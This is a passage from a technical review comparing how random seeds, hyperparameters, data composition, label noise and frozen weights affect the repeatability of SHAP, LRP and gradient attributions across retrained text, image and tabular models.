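| Activation function | Change in weights, continued | Change in weights, from scratch | Change in gradients, continued | Change in gradients, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.53 | 3.50 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Softplus, setting 10 | 1.37 | 2.60 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, setting 5 | 1.23 | 1.97 | 0.070 | 0.076 |

With ReLU, continuing training from the old weights more than halved the change in the weights, but reduced the change in the gradients by only about a fifth. The weights can differ a lot while the explanations stay fairly similar. The comparison is partly confounded because Meyer and colleagues trained the continued models for longer.

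Stronger weight decay had a much larger effect. For models retrained from scratch, the average change in the gradients was 0.295 with no decay, 0.150 with a decay of 0.001 and 0.003 with a decay of 0.01. Part of this drop is probably due to scale, because weight decay makes the output less sensitive to the inputs, which shrinks the gradients and therefore the differences between them. However, models with stronger decay also agreed better on which five features mattered most, a measure that does not depend on scale.

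Meyer and colleagues also measured Kernel SHAP values for models they retrained from scratch with ReLU and a decay of 0.001. The next table compares the five features with the largest SHAP values before and after retraining. Two features count as matching only if their SHAP values have the same sign.

| Dataset | Number of features | Average share of top five that match | Cases where all five match |
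|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 18 | 61% | 5% |
| Home equity loans | 23 | 70% | 9% |
| Adult income | 6 | 84% | 32% |

This is direct evidence that a modest change in the data can change SHAP values in models of similar accuracy. The high figure for adult income means less than it seems, because two random choices of five out of six features share 83% of their features on average, before considering signs. Some of the disagreement comes from Kernel SHAP's own sampling. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input, was by far the most stable of the four explanation methods they tested.

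On the home equity data, the shift changed the gradients more when the learning rate was higher, the batches were smaller or the old model had trained for more epochs. Meyer and colleagues suggest that longer training and larger steps give the two training paths more opportunity to diverge. Low learning rates and short training might therefore also make fine-tuned language models less sensitive to small changes in the data. However, a model that has barely moved from its starting weights may look stable only because it has learned little.

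Their advice to use as much weight decay as accuracy allows may not help much in fine-tuning. The theory assumes that training continues until the error reaches its minimum, by which time weight decay has had its full effect. In a run as short as Maeda and Lu's, even ten times as much decay would hardly change the weights.

### A different mixture of examples

Changing the mixture of training data changes the patterns a model can learn, beyond the chance variation that comes from drawing a new sample from the same source. In *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020) trained classifiers to recognise offensive German tweets. They kept the same 5,147 offensive tweets and replaced the 10,420 inoffensive ones with tweets from left-wing accounts, right-wing accounts or a politically neutral sample, matched by topic. The classifiers were small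 networks that learned their word representations from scratch.

The researchers then compared SHAP values for one left-wing, one neutral and one right-wing classifier. One offensive tweet contained "Gutmenschen", a term for do-gooders that the German right often uses as an insult. The word's SHAP value was 0.45 in the left-wing classifier, 0.36 in the neutral one and 0.09 in the right-wing one, which wrongly rated the tweet inoffensive. The term and its variants appeared 54 times in the right-wing data, 38 times in the left-wing data and 39 times in the neutral data. The right-wing tweets were all labelled "inoffensive", so the classifier trained on them had more opportunity to learn that the word was harmless.

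The word's SHAP values differed by 0.09 between the left-wing and neutral classifiers, even though it was almost equally common in their data, which is a reason to be cautious about this explanation. Other words in the data could have caused the difference. The random seed could have too, since Wich and colleagues explained only one trained model for each dataset. They also chose the two tweets they analysed from those that a politically biased classifier had got wrong, which makes large differences more likely. The classifiers' average F1 scores also differed, at 84.8% with neutral data, 83.1% with left-wing data and 78.7% with right-wing data.

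Political differences in pretraining text can also carry over to a fine-tuned model. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) gives examples of hateful posts that two models pretrained on left-leaning text detected and two pretrained on right-leaning text missed, as well as examples of the reverse. The hate speech detectors' overall accuracy stayed fairly similar, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The study compared the models' predictions but not their SHAP values.

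### Swapping the instruction data between models

The mixture of fine-tuning data may matter less than the choice of pretrained model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this on two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which developers had fine-tuned on different sets of instructions and model answers. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset with LoRA, using three seeds for each of the four combinations.

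Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the model to choose a level of spending, either directly or after asking whether it would spend more than 74%. The bias score is the scaled difference between the two answers. Each fine-tuned model has a list of 32 scores, and they checked whether these lists were more alike for models with the same pretraining or for models with the same instruction data.

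| Grouping | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Same instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score measures how clearly the groups separate, with a maximum of 1. Pretraining separated the models better than the instruction data did, but its score was only 0.104, which indicates a lot of overlap. Models with different pretraining were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues also found that pretraining separated models better than instruction data in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned without LoRA.

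The seed had a moderate effect on the bias scores. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, and bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than general-knowledge test scores did. When Itzhak and colleagues averaged the bias scores across their three seeds, the averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

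This suggests that two copies of the same language model could have fairly similar attribution values even if they are fine-tuned on different data. But the two pretrained models differ in size, design and pretraining data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the pretraining data. General instructions also contain little about cognitive biases, whereas the labels in a classification dataset directly train the model to give particular answers. Changing those labels, or the words that appear with them, could have a much larger effect on a classifier's SHAP values.

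### When the effects of examples do not add up

The effect of a training example can depend on the other examples in the dataset, so the effect of a dataset is not always the sum of its parts. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some sets of examples had almost no effect on a behaviour when the researchers trained a model on them alone, but a strong effect when they added ordinary examples of the same kind that did not show the behaviour themselves.

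The proposed explanation is a simple regression model. In the original set, a distinctive feature appears in every example, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether the behaviour goes with that feature or with the task in general. The added examples have the same task without the feature or the behaviour, and with this contrast the behaviour can be linked to the feature. Unrelated examples provide much less contrast and usually had a weaker effect or none. The regression model leaves out the effect of the optimiser, and most of the experiments used small language models, LoRA and data built for the purpose.

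The same reasoning applies to redundant words such as "waste" and "money" in the film reviews. Adding positive reviews that mention money can shift the SHAP values towards "waste", even if the negative reviews stay the same. Removing examples one at a time, as Black and colleagues did, can miss this effect, because removing one of many similar positive reviews makes little difference, while removing all of them might change which word the model uses.

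### Noisier labels

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports that models often remain accurate when label errors are random, but that even a few errors can reduce accuracy significantly when they depend on the examples' features. The study did not measure attribution values, but the Shapley formula suggests how each kind of error might affect them.

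Suppose that someone flips a random share *r* of the labels in a task with two classes. If *p* is the true probability that a review is positive, the probability that its label is positive becomes

$$r + (1-2r)\,p$$

When 20% of labels are flipped at random, a label that had probability *p* for a given text now has probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*. A model that learned these new probabilities perfectly, for masked texts as well as full ones, would have SHAP values 0.6 times as large as before, because the Shapley formula is linear and the constant 0.2 cancels out. The ranking of words by SHAP value would stay the same.

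But the differences between runs may not shrink along with the SHAP values. If they stayed the same size, a reliability of 0.66 would fall to 0.41, because the variance of the part of the values that recurs across runs would fall to 36% of what it was. Real models can also memorise individual wrong labels, which could increase the differences between runs. Llama-2's results depended heavily on the seed when 40% of the labels were flipped, which is consistent with this.

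Labeling errors that depend on the features can change the recurring part. If annotators often mislabel positive reviews of comedies as negative, the word "comedy" becomes a predictor of negative labels in the training data. Averaging over seeds would not remove this error, as with the surgical ink in the skin cancer images.

Irrelevant input features can also make SHAP values less consistent. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) reports that SHAP rankings of biological molecules varied between training runs, and varied more as the researchers added irrelevant features. Some top-ranked molecules occasionally fell to the bottom in another run. The researchers suspect that a network with more irrelevant features has more ways to reduce its training error by chance.

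For fine-tuned language models, the closest evidence on imprecise labels is the low reliability in Maeda and Lu's comparison of Native American and White students. The labels there were very imprecise, but the dataset was also small, and either may have lowered the reliability. An experiment could isolate the effect of the labels by adding random errors of known size to the scores for girls and boys, keeping the questions and the number of updates the same, and training models with several seeds at each level of noise.

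## Repeated fine-tuning of text classifiers, with attributions compared

Several research groups have trained the same text classifier repeatedly and compared the attribution values. Most changed only the random seed, so their results show how much the values vary from seed to seed. A new learning rate or dataset has to change the values by more than that for its effect to be visible in a single run. Some groups also repeated the comparison on different datasets, which indicates what kinds of data make attribution values repeatable.

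### Early experiments and weight averaging

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained two older kinds of neural network, convolutional and recurrent, with ten seeds on each of several datasets. The networks started from pretrained representations of single words, not from a pretrained language model. Madhyastha and Jain computed attributions with attention, gradients and LIME, which, like SHAP, hides words and fits a simple model to the changes in output. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. Attention was most consistent for single sentences from film reviews and least consistent for hospital notes, which averaged more than 1,800 words.

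Their remedy was to average the weights within each run. After every update, the code adds the current weights to a running average, and at the end of each epoch it replaces the weights with that average and continues training. A variant adds weights to the average only after unusually large changes. For the convolutional networks, averaging reduced the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds by 72% on average, and attention, gradients and LIME all became more consistent. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.9% on the diabetes data but stayed about the same or rose on most datasets, so the networks had not simply learned less.

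With this method, the explanation describes the model that people use, unlike an average of SHAP values over several runs. However, Madhyastha and Jain did not try the method on fine-tuned language models, which usually train for only a few epochs.

### Pairs of fine-tuned models

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four datasets. For each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, they trained two copies that differed only in the starting weights of the new output layers. The two copies in each pair gave the same prediction for 88% to 98% of texts, and the researchers compared attribution values only on those texts.

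One of the texts praises a film as "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". Both models classified the text as positive. For one model, the top quarter of tokens by gradient included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", and for the other it included "heart", "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" were on both lists.

The researchers also calculated Kernel SHAP values, so this is one of the few experiments to compare SHAP values between fine-tuned language models. The intersection over union of the top quarter of tokens averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.75. At that average, two models share about 79% of their top tokens, whereas two random selections would share 25%. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the explainer.

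Two runs can agree on attribution values even if those values don't reflect what the models learned about the task. To test for this, the group replaced one trained model's output layers with random ones and left the rest unchanged. For simple gradients, the overlap between the original and altered models was 0.69, about the same as the 0.68 between two fully trained models, so these gradients seem to depend mostly on the layers below the output layers and on the text itself. For SHAP, the overlap was only 0.29, so SHAP values depended much more on the trained output layers.

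Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT twice on each of four sentiment datasets and found correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 between the two runs' attribution values. The correlations were lower for datasets with longer texts. They used gradients, attention and layer-wise relevance propagation, and ignored whether a word counted for or against the prediction. Some of the agreement may therefore have little to do with sentiment. They also did not check that the two models were equally accurate or made the same predictions.

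In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) found that attribution values for whole sentences agreed better between runs than those for single tokens. Redundant words are a likely reason. If "waste" gets the credit in one run and "money" gets it in another, the total for a sentence containing "waste of money" can stay the same. Using sentences also reduces explainer noise. A text of eight sentences has only 256 subsets, so the explainer can evaluate all of them. However, sentence values don't show which word mattered, which the writers of exam questions in Maeda and Lu's study would need to know.

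### One hundred equally accurate models

Researchers at UCLouvain in Belgium fine-tuned each model 200 times, because two runs can't show how attribution values are distributed across all possible runs. In the first experiment, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model similar to RoBERTa, to separate news articles from opinion pieces (*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, 2024). They used 8,000 articles from a Belgian broadcaster and the same hyperparameters in every run.

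They then selected models that were about equally accurate. If the best model in a group has accuracy *a*, the worst has accuracy *b*, and the test set has *n* articles, they calculated

$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

and treated the group as equivalent if *z* was below 1.96. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6% over all 200 models, and from 95.4% to 96.6% among the best 100. With 1,000 test articles, *z* for those 100 is 1.94, so they only just qualify. A non-significant difference does not prove that the models are equally good, but the selection turned out to matter little, because attribution values agreed about as well among all 200 models as among the best 100.

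The researchers also used only texts for which all the selected models predicted the same class, so differences in attribution values can't come from different predictions. This restriction probably excludes the most ambiguous texts, on which the models' attribution values may differ even more.

Their attribution method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It passes the model's output back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it, until every token has a share. LRP involves no random sampling, so it adds no explainer noise. But unlike SHAP, it doesn't use the model's outputs for masked texts, so SHAP values for the same 100 models could be either more or less repeatable than the LRP attributions.

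### Correlation with the mean explanation

Comparing 100 models pair by pair takes 4,950 comparisons per text. In later work, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, recommended correlating each model's attribution values with an average over other models. In the simplest version, the average covers all the others:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\mathrm{corr}\bigl(a_s,\ \bar a_{-s}\bigr)$$

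In this formula, *m* is the number of models, *a*ₛ is the list of values that model *s* gives to the words of one text, and *ā*₋ₛ is the average of the other models' lists. Leaving model *s* out of the average prevents its own values from inflating the correlation. The result is 1 if all the models agree perfectly and about 0 if their values are unrelated.

Like any correlation, this measure ignores a constant added to every word's value in one run. It can also hide separate groups of explanations. If half the models highlighted punctuation and the other half highlighted names, the average would highlight both, which no single model does. Bogaert and colleagues therefore also plot the distribution of each word's values.

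A single run correlates more strongly with the mean of many runs than with another single run, so the two correlations are not directly comparable. Under the earlier model of reliability, averaging 99 runs keeps the recurring part, *T*, and removes almost all of the run-specific part, *E*. The correlation between one run and that average is therefore about √ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two single runs. For example, a correlation of 0.7 with the mean corresponds to about 0.5 between two runs.

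### Results for French articles

In the 2024 experiment, Bogaert and colleagues correlated the models' attribution values with each other, rather than with the mean, on two news texts of about 50 tokens each. Among the 100 most accurate models, the correlation was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take about 50 runs for the first text and about 12 for the second, compared with five or six for Maeda and Lu's models.

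A reader would easily notice the differences. For one article about a parliamentary motion, the attributions for two of the models mainly highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while those for a third highlighted the political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". All three models classified the article correctly. A reader could conclude from the first two that the model relies on style, and from the third that it relies on subject matter.

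For comparison, the researchers trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the share of adjectives. Its accuracy was only 88.9%, but training always leads to the same solution, so its explanations do not depend on a seed. They could still change with a different sample of articles.

Two texts are a small basis for a general estimate, and a later experiment found better agreement on news. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CamemBERT with 100 seeds on a broader set of 8,000 Belgian articles and explained ten excerpts. The average correlation with the mean was generally between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. The next table gives the results on both scales. Asterisks mark figures converted with the formula for one run against the average of 99 others.

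| Study | Method | Correlation between two runs | Correlation with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maeda and Lu, two kinds of model | SHAP | 0.60, 0.66 | 0.77\*, 0.81\* |
| Wu and Ong, sentiment | Gradients, LRP, attention | 0.73 to 0.91 | 0.85\* to 0.95\* |
| Bogaert and colleagues (2024), two news texts | LRP | 0.15, 0.42 | 0.38\*, 0.65\* |
| Bogaert and colleagues (2026), news | LRP | 0.37\* to 0.64\* | 0.6 to 0.8 |
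| Bogaert and colleagues (2026), opinion | LRP | 0.17\* to 0.26\* | 0.4 to 0.5 |

The conversions are approximate, and the studies calculated their correlations differently. Maeda and Lu pooled the tokens of many questions, while the Louvain researchers calculated a separate correlation for each text. Even so, the range is too wide for any single figure to represent the normal effect of a new seed. A researcher who wants to know whether a new learning rate changes attribution values has to measure the effect of changing the seed on the same model and texts, with the same attribution method.

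Agreement was much lower for the single most important word than for the whole text. When the researchers kept only each model's *k* highest values and set the rest to zero, the correlation with the mean rose as *k* increased, levelling off at about 20 words for opinion and 60 for news. Much of the agreement over a whole text may therefore come from words with low importance in most models.

The study also asked 42 people to classify the same excerpts and highlight the words that had influenced them. People agreed more than the models did on the most important words, but the models often agreed more across all words. People were also slightly more consistent on opinion than on news, while the models were more consistent on news. Explanations therefore vary between people as well as between models, although people read a text differently from one another, while the models differ only because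 of random choices in training.

### Changing the dataset and repeating the runs

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) used the same design in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* to find out which properties of a dataset make attribution values repeatable. They fine-tuned 200 models on each dataset, kept 100 equally accurate ones, and again used LRP. For English texts they used RoBERTa-base, with a learning rate of 0.00002, a batch size of 16 and one epoch.

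The first experiment used 10,000 ten-word sentences. Every sentence contained "John" if it belonged to one class and "James" if it belonged to the other. All the models reached 100% accuracy, and their attribution values agreed almost perfectly and were concentrated almost entirely on the name. This suggests that LRP can find the deciding word when there is only one.

Loncour and colleagues then shuffled the words within each sentence and trained new models. The shuffling didn't change the dataset's words, their frequencies, or the rule for the label. Agreement fell slightly, but the difference was statistically significant for all but one of the texts they compared. They suggest that the models pick up small, irrelevant relations between words, which LRP includes in the explanation.

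In another experiment, they kept the "John" sentences but replaced "James" with a random word. The task was still perfectly learnable, but only the absence of "John" now identified the second class. For that class, the correlation with the mean fell to about 0.7. An attribution method can credit only words that are in the text, so it has nothing obvious to highlight. Words at the beginning and end of the sentence and near the replaced word tended to get slightly more credit, which may be why the correlation did not fall to zero.

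SHAP might have a similar problem. If a model treats a fully masked text as one without "John", its output for that text is close to its output for the full sentence. By local accuracy, the SHAP values must then sum to nearly zero, and small differences between runs could determine their order. Loncour and colleagues did not test this. Many classes used in practice, such as "not offensive" or Maeda and Lu's "neither", are defined at least partly by what a text lacks.

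Finally, Loncour and colleagues compared the French task of separating news from opinion with another real task, telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts. Agreement was higher for the abstracts, and this difference was the largest effect they found. They think this is because many words occur in only one of the two sciences, while news and opinion articles share most of their vocabulary. But the tasks also differed in language and pretrained model, and the abstracts were less than half as long as the French articles.

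Vocabulary might also explain why the models agreed more on news than on opinion. In the 2024 experiment, the words that received the most credit in news articles were mostly of a few kinds, such as days of the week and verbs that introduce quotations. The top words for opinion were much more varied, including "unemployed", "bubble" and "Hitler". If news has a small set of reliable markers and opinion does not, different runs can learn to recognise opinion in more varied ways.

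### What the edited datasets reveal about data composition

In the experiments with names, the researchers changed only the sentences and kept the pretrained model, the hyperparameters and the number of examples the same. They averaged over 100 models, so a few unlucky seeds can't explain the differences in agreement. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the composition of the training data affects how repeatable attribution values are. Real tasks can confound composition with other properties, as the comparison of abstracts and articles does.

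However, the researchers changed the sentences they explained along with the training data. They explained the models trained on shuffled sentences using shuffled sentences too, so part of the drop in agreement could come from the harder inputs. The "John" sentences are in both the "James" dataset and the dataset with random words, so explaining the same "John" sentences with both sets of models would isolate the effect of changing the other class's training examples.

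Loncour and colleagues measured how repeatable attribution values are within each dataset (in the earlier notation, how large *E* is compared with *T*), but not how far *T* moves when the data change. Attribution values could be perfectly repeatable on each of two datasets and still credit different words.

Wu and Ong compared attribution values between BERT models fine-tuned on film reviews, restaurant reviews and tweets. They averaged each word's values over the texts in which it appeared, then correlated these averages between models. The correlations were strong for all their attribution methods, even their attention method, whose top words affected accuracy little more than random words did. Averaging over many texts also removes much of the variation in single explanations. The result is therefore weak evidence that a user would get the same explanation for a particular text after a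 change of training data.

### Frozen and quantised models

None of these studies compared attribution values across learning rates, batch sizes or numbers of epochs. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers used one seed to test learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001 and batch sizes from 1 to 64, but only to find the most accurate combination, which they then used for all 200 models. Loncour and colleagues used a larger batch and one epoch instead of two for the same news and opinion task, but they computed attributions for different texts, so comparing the two experiments would not isolate the effect of the settings.

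The closest test of a training choice compares fine-tuning the whole model with training only the new output layers. In *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, Bogaert and Standaert trained only the output layers of CamemBERT, keeping its pretrained weights frozen, again with 200 seeds. Average accuracy was 96.0% for both the frozen and the fully fine-tuned models, but the frozen models' attribution values varied much less. Bogaert and colleagues report that in a 51-word text, the top seven words from each of 100 frozen models included only ten different words in total, while those from the fully fine-tuned models included most of the words in the text.

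The words with the most credit also differed between the frozen and fully fine-tuned models. In a short text about police, the words for "policemen" and "rushed" tended to get the most credit in the frozen models, while "according to the journalists", at the end of the text, got more credit in the fully fine-tuned ones. These patterns appear across 100 seeds, so the seed can't plausibly explain them. This suggests that a training choice can shift the recurring part, *T*, without changing accuracy. But this is only one text, and the frozen models were also trained for 20 epochs instead of two.

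Bogaert and Standaert warn that freezing hides the problem more than it solves it. All the frozen models share one set of pretrained weights, which also depend on random choices. Another pretraining run might give equally accurate frozen models that highlight different words, but pretraining many models to check would take a lot of computation. Low-rank adapters also keep the pretrained weights frozen, but they change the model's internal calculations, so the result from training only the output layer may not apply to them.

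The same researchers also tested quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. Four-bit quantisation had little effect on accuracy or on which words got the most credit, but it did not make the attribution values more repeatable, and it made them more variable for the frozen models. The researchers quantised the models after training, when the seed had already had its effect, so there was little reason to expect rounding to bring the runs closer together. They did not test quantising the pretrained model before fine-tuning, which could have a different effect.

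The Louvain experiments also changed the starting weights, data order and dropout together with each seed, so they can't show the effect of each one separately. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that, in models for images and tabular data, sources of randomness differ in how they affect predictions and explanations.

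## Attribution experiments on image and table models

Networks that classify images or table rows can be small enough to train thousands of times. Researchers have used them to vary hyperparameters that the text experiments kept fixed, and to measure how much of the variation in SHAP values comes from the explainer rather than the model.

### Telling models apart by their SHAP values

*Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) retrained image classifiers with a different random seed, order of training data or dropout rate. Most of the classifiers recognised handwritten digits. The others were fine-tuned from a pretrained network, DenseNet-121, to detect oedema (a build-up of fluid) in chest X-rays, which makes them closer to fine-tuned language models.

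To compare two models, they computed each model's SHAP values for the test images and trained a logistic regression to tell which model a set of values came from. If the logistic regression is right with frequency *M*, the two models' separability is 2|*M* − 0.5|, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. The consistency score is 1 minus the average separability over all α pairs of models:

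$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\bigl|M_{(a,b)} - 0.5\bigr|$$

The last column of the table converts each score back into the average accuracy of the logistic regression.

| Model | Task | Accuracy on the task | Consistency of SHAP values | Models told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94% | 0.94 | 53% of the time |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 76% | 0.33 | 83% |
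| Three DenseNet-121s voting | X-rays | 81% | 0.34 | 83% |
| Ensemble of ten residual networks | Digits | 99% | 0.22 | 89% |
| Network with two hidden layers | Digits | 98% | 0.07 | 97% |
| Convolutional network | Digits | 99% | 0.07 | 97% |
| Single residual network | Digits | 99% | 0 | 100% |

Training a support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes. This problem has one best solution, so changing the seed or the order of the data hardly affects the model or its SHAP values.

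A score of 0 means that the two models' SHAP values are distinguishable, but they can still be very similar. Suppose that two models give identical SHAP values for digit images, except that the second model's value for each of the 784 pixels is shifted by 0.15 standard deviations, always in the same direction for a given pixel. The two sets of values would correlate at about 0.99. But the small shifts add up over 784 pixels, and if the pixels vary independently, a logistic regression could identify the right model about 98% of the time, which would give a consistency score of 0.04.

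The score can also be high when the two models disagree, because the logistic regression takes one set of values at a time, with no comparison of the two models on the same image. If the two models gave credit to different pixels in each image, but neither had a pattern that recurred across images, the logistic regression would have nothing to learn and the score would be close to 1. The 0.33 for X-rays therefore can't be compared with Maeda and Lu's correlations.

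Watson and colleagues found similar scores whichever setting they changed, and concluded that deep networks are sensitive to all training hyperparameters. For the network with two hidden layers, the scores were 0.066 for a new seed, 0.062 for a new data order and 0.069 for a new dropout rate. These scores are too close to the bottom of the scale to support a comparison. When the logistic regression is already right 97% of the time, its score can hardly show whether one change moves the SHAP values further than another. The study also did not vary the learning rate.

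Voting raised accuracy on the X-rays by about five percentage points but left consistency almost unchanged. Averaging several models should make their SHAP values correlate more strongly, as it did for gradients in Black and colleagues' experiments, but a classifier may still detect a small remaining difference. The shared pretrained weights might explain why the X-rays scored higher than most digit networks, but this is only a guess because the two tasks also differ in the size and number of images.

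The researchers attributed the inconsistency to the models rather than the explainer because standard measures of explanation quality, such as how well the values predict the effect of changing the input, were only weakly related to consistency. Explaining one model twice with fresh random samples would be a more direct check, but their conclusion is probably right for these networks. Sampling noise unrelated to the model makes two sets of values harder to tell apart, so it would raise the score. Noise could lower the score only if it affected all of one model's explanations in the same way, for example because they shared a random sample of reference images.

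This method would need some adaptation for text, because token positions don't correspond across texts the way pixel positions do across images. A researcher could instead give the classifier the average SHAP value of each word in the vocabulary. This would show whether a run tends to rely on certain words, but not whether two runs agree on a particular text.

Attributions are more stable when the pretrained part of an image model stays frozen, as they were for the French text classifiers. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained small output networks on frozen image models to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. Across ten seeds, attributions from the same pretrained model usually agreed well, but those from different pretrained models agreed only weakly, even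 when the models predicted people's ratings about equally well. This supports Bogaert and Standaert's warning that freezing hides variation from pretraining, although these image models also differed in design.

### The learning rate and the seed side by side

In the Bank of England working paper *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (2023), Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues made the comparison that is missing for text. They trained networks to predict credit card defaults from the records of 30,000 customers in Taiwan, varying the seed, learning rate, number of epochs, hidden layer size and optimiser. They did the same with two kinds of sequence network, LSTM and GRU, which predicted the daily returns of British shares. The team computed SHAP values for all of these networks with DeepLIFT SHAP, a fast approximation that works backwards through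 the layers.

The similarity score for each pair of models is the average absolute difference in their SHAP values, rescaled so that the most similar pair scores 100 and the least similar scores 0. A second score compares their predictions in the same way. A regression then estimates how many points each kind of change takes off these scores. For shares, the table covers the period before the 2007–08 financial crisis.

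| | Defaults, SHAP | Defaults, predictions | Shares (LSTM), SHAP | Shares (LSTM), predictions | Shares (GRU), SHAP | Shares (GRU), predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no changes | 52.8 | 73.9 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 52.0 | 85.0 |
| New seed | −3.9 | −8.3 | −6.4 | −3.9 | −8.0 | −1.2 |
| New learning rate | −3.7 | −3.9 | −3.1 | −17.3 | −3.9 | −20.5 |
| New hidden layer size | −3.7 | −6.2 | −3.8 | −2.6 | −3.7 | −2.3 |

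Changing the learning rate lowered the similarity of SHAP values by three or four points in each case, no more than changing the seed did. For the share data, the learning rate had by far the largest effect on predictions but only about half the seed's effect on SHAP values. A hyperparameter's effect on predictions may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on SHAP values. A wider range of learning rates could have given a larger effect.

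The first row of the table is odd. Two models with the same seed and settings should be identical and score 100, but the regression predicts a score between 52 and 60 for their SHAP values. No such pair was in the data, since any two models differed in at least one setting, so the regression extrapolated. The low figure suggests that the effects do not add up. A first change of any kind may move the SHAP values most of the way, and further changes may add little. If so, a new learning rate acts partly like a new seed, by sending training down a different path. (The researchers mention another possibility, that their software does not give exactly repeatable results even with a fixed seed.)

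Kumar and colleagues also conclude from the higher prediction scores that explanations vary more than predictions. The scores don't support this conclusion, because each scale has its own end points, set by the most and least similar pairs. One model with very unusual predictions would push the prediction scores of all pairs that don't include it towards 100.

Their comparison of equally accurate models has a similar weakness. Among networks that were more than 78% accurate at predicting defaults, a customer's most recent repayment status was the most important feature in 34% and sex in 9%. But 77.9% of the customers did not default, so a model that always predicts no default would be almost as accurate as the worst of these networks. Some of the networks may have learned very little, which would leave SHAP with little to divide among the features. The study also did not run SHAP twice on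 any model, so the figures include an unknown amount of noise from SHAP itself.

### Thirty thousand networks and one seed

*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger set of models, an existing collection with 30,000 small image classifiers for each of four datasets. Each network had randomly drawn hyperparameters, including the optimiser, learning rate, weight penalty, dropout rate, activation function and method of setting the starting weights, but all used the same random seed.

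Because the hyperparameters were random, the researchers could estimate their causal effects, as with random assignment in a drug trial. To find the effect of the Adam optimiser on one image, for example, they compared the predictions of networks trained with Adam and networks trained with other optimisers, averaging over the remaining hyperparameters. They measured the effect on the image's attribution values in the same way, then correlated the two kinds of effect. If attributions only followed predictions, a hyperparameter that changed one a lot would also change the other a lot. As a benchmark, they used an "explanation" that just repeats the prediction, for which the correlation is 1.

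A hyperparameter can affect an attribution by changing the prediction, which gives the attribution method a different output to explain. It can also change how the network reaches its output, even if the output stays the same. To separate these two effects, the researchers shuffled the predictions among the networks and recomputed the attributions, so that each network's attribution explained a prediction that no longer depended on that network's hyperparameters. Any correlation that remains after the shuffling comes from the second effect, and the drop from the original correlation roughly measures the first.

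They sorted the networks into eight groups by accuracy. For simple gradients and integrated gradients (which average gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one), the correlation rose with accuracy but reached only about 0.5, then fell in the top 1% of networks. The amount of the hyperparameters' influence that ran through the prediction fell further below the benchmark as accuracy rose. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, two other gradient methods, almost none of the influence ran through the prediction.

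Karimi and colleagues consider this a fault in the attribution methods because they think hyperparameters should affect an explanation mainly through the prediction. But that standard is too strict for a method meant to describe how a model works. In the two-word example, models A and B gave the same output for the full text but relied on different words, so their correct SHAP values differ. This analysis would count the whole difference as direct influence, and therefore as a fault. The most accurate networks also make increasingly similar predictions, so there is less variation in predictions for the attributions to reflect. The experiment can't show whether the widening gap means that attributions become less faithful as models improve or that accurate models continue to differ internally after their predictions have converged.

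Sorting by accuracy also weakens the comparison with a drug trial. The learning rate and the optimiser are independent across the whole collection, but they may not be among the most accurate networks, because a high learning rate may work well only with certain optimisers. Within that group, the apparent effect of the optimiser could be partly due to the learning rate.

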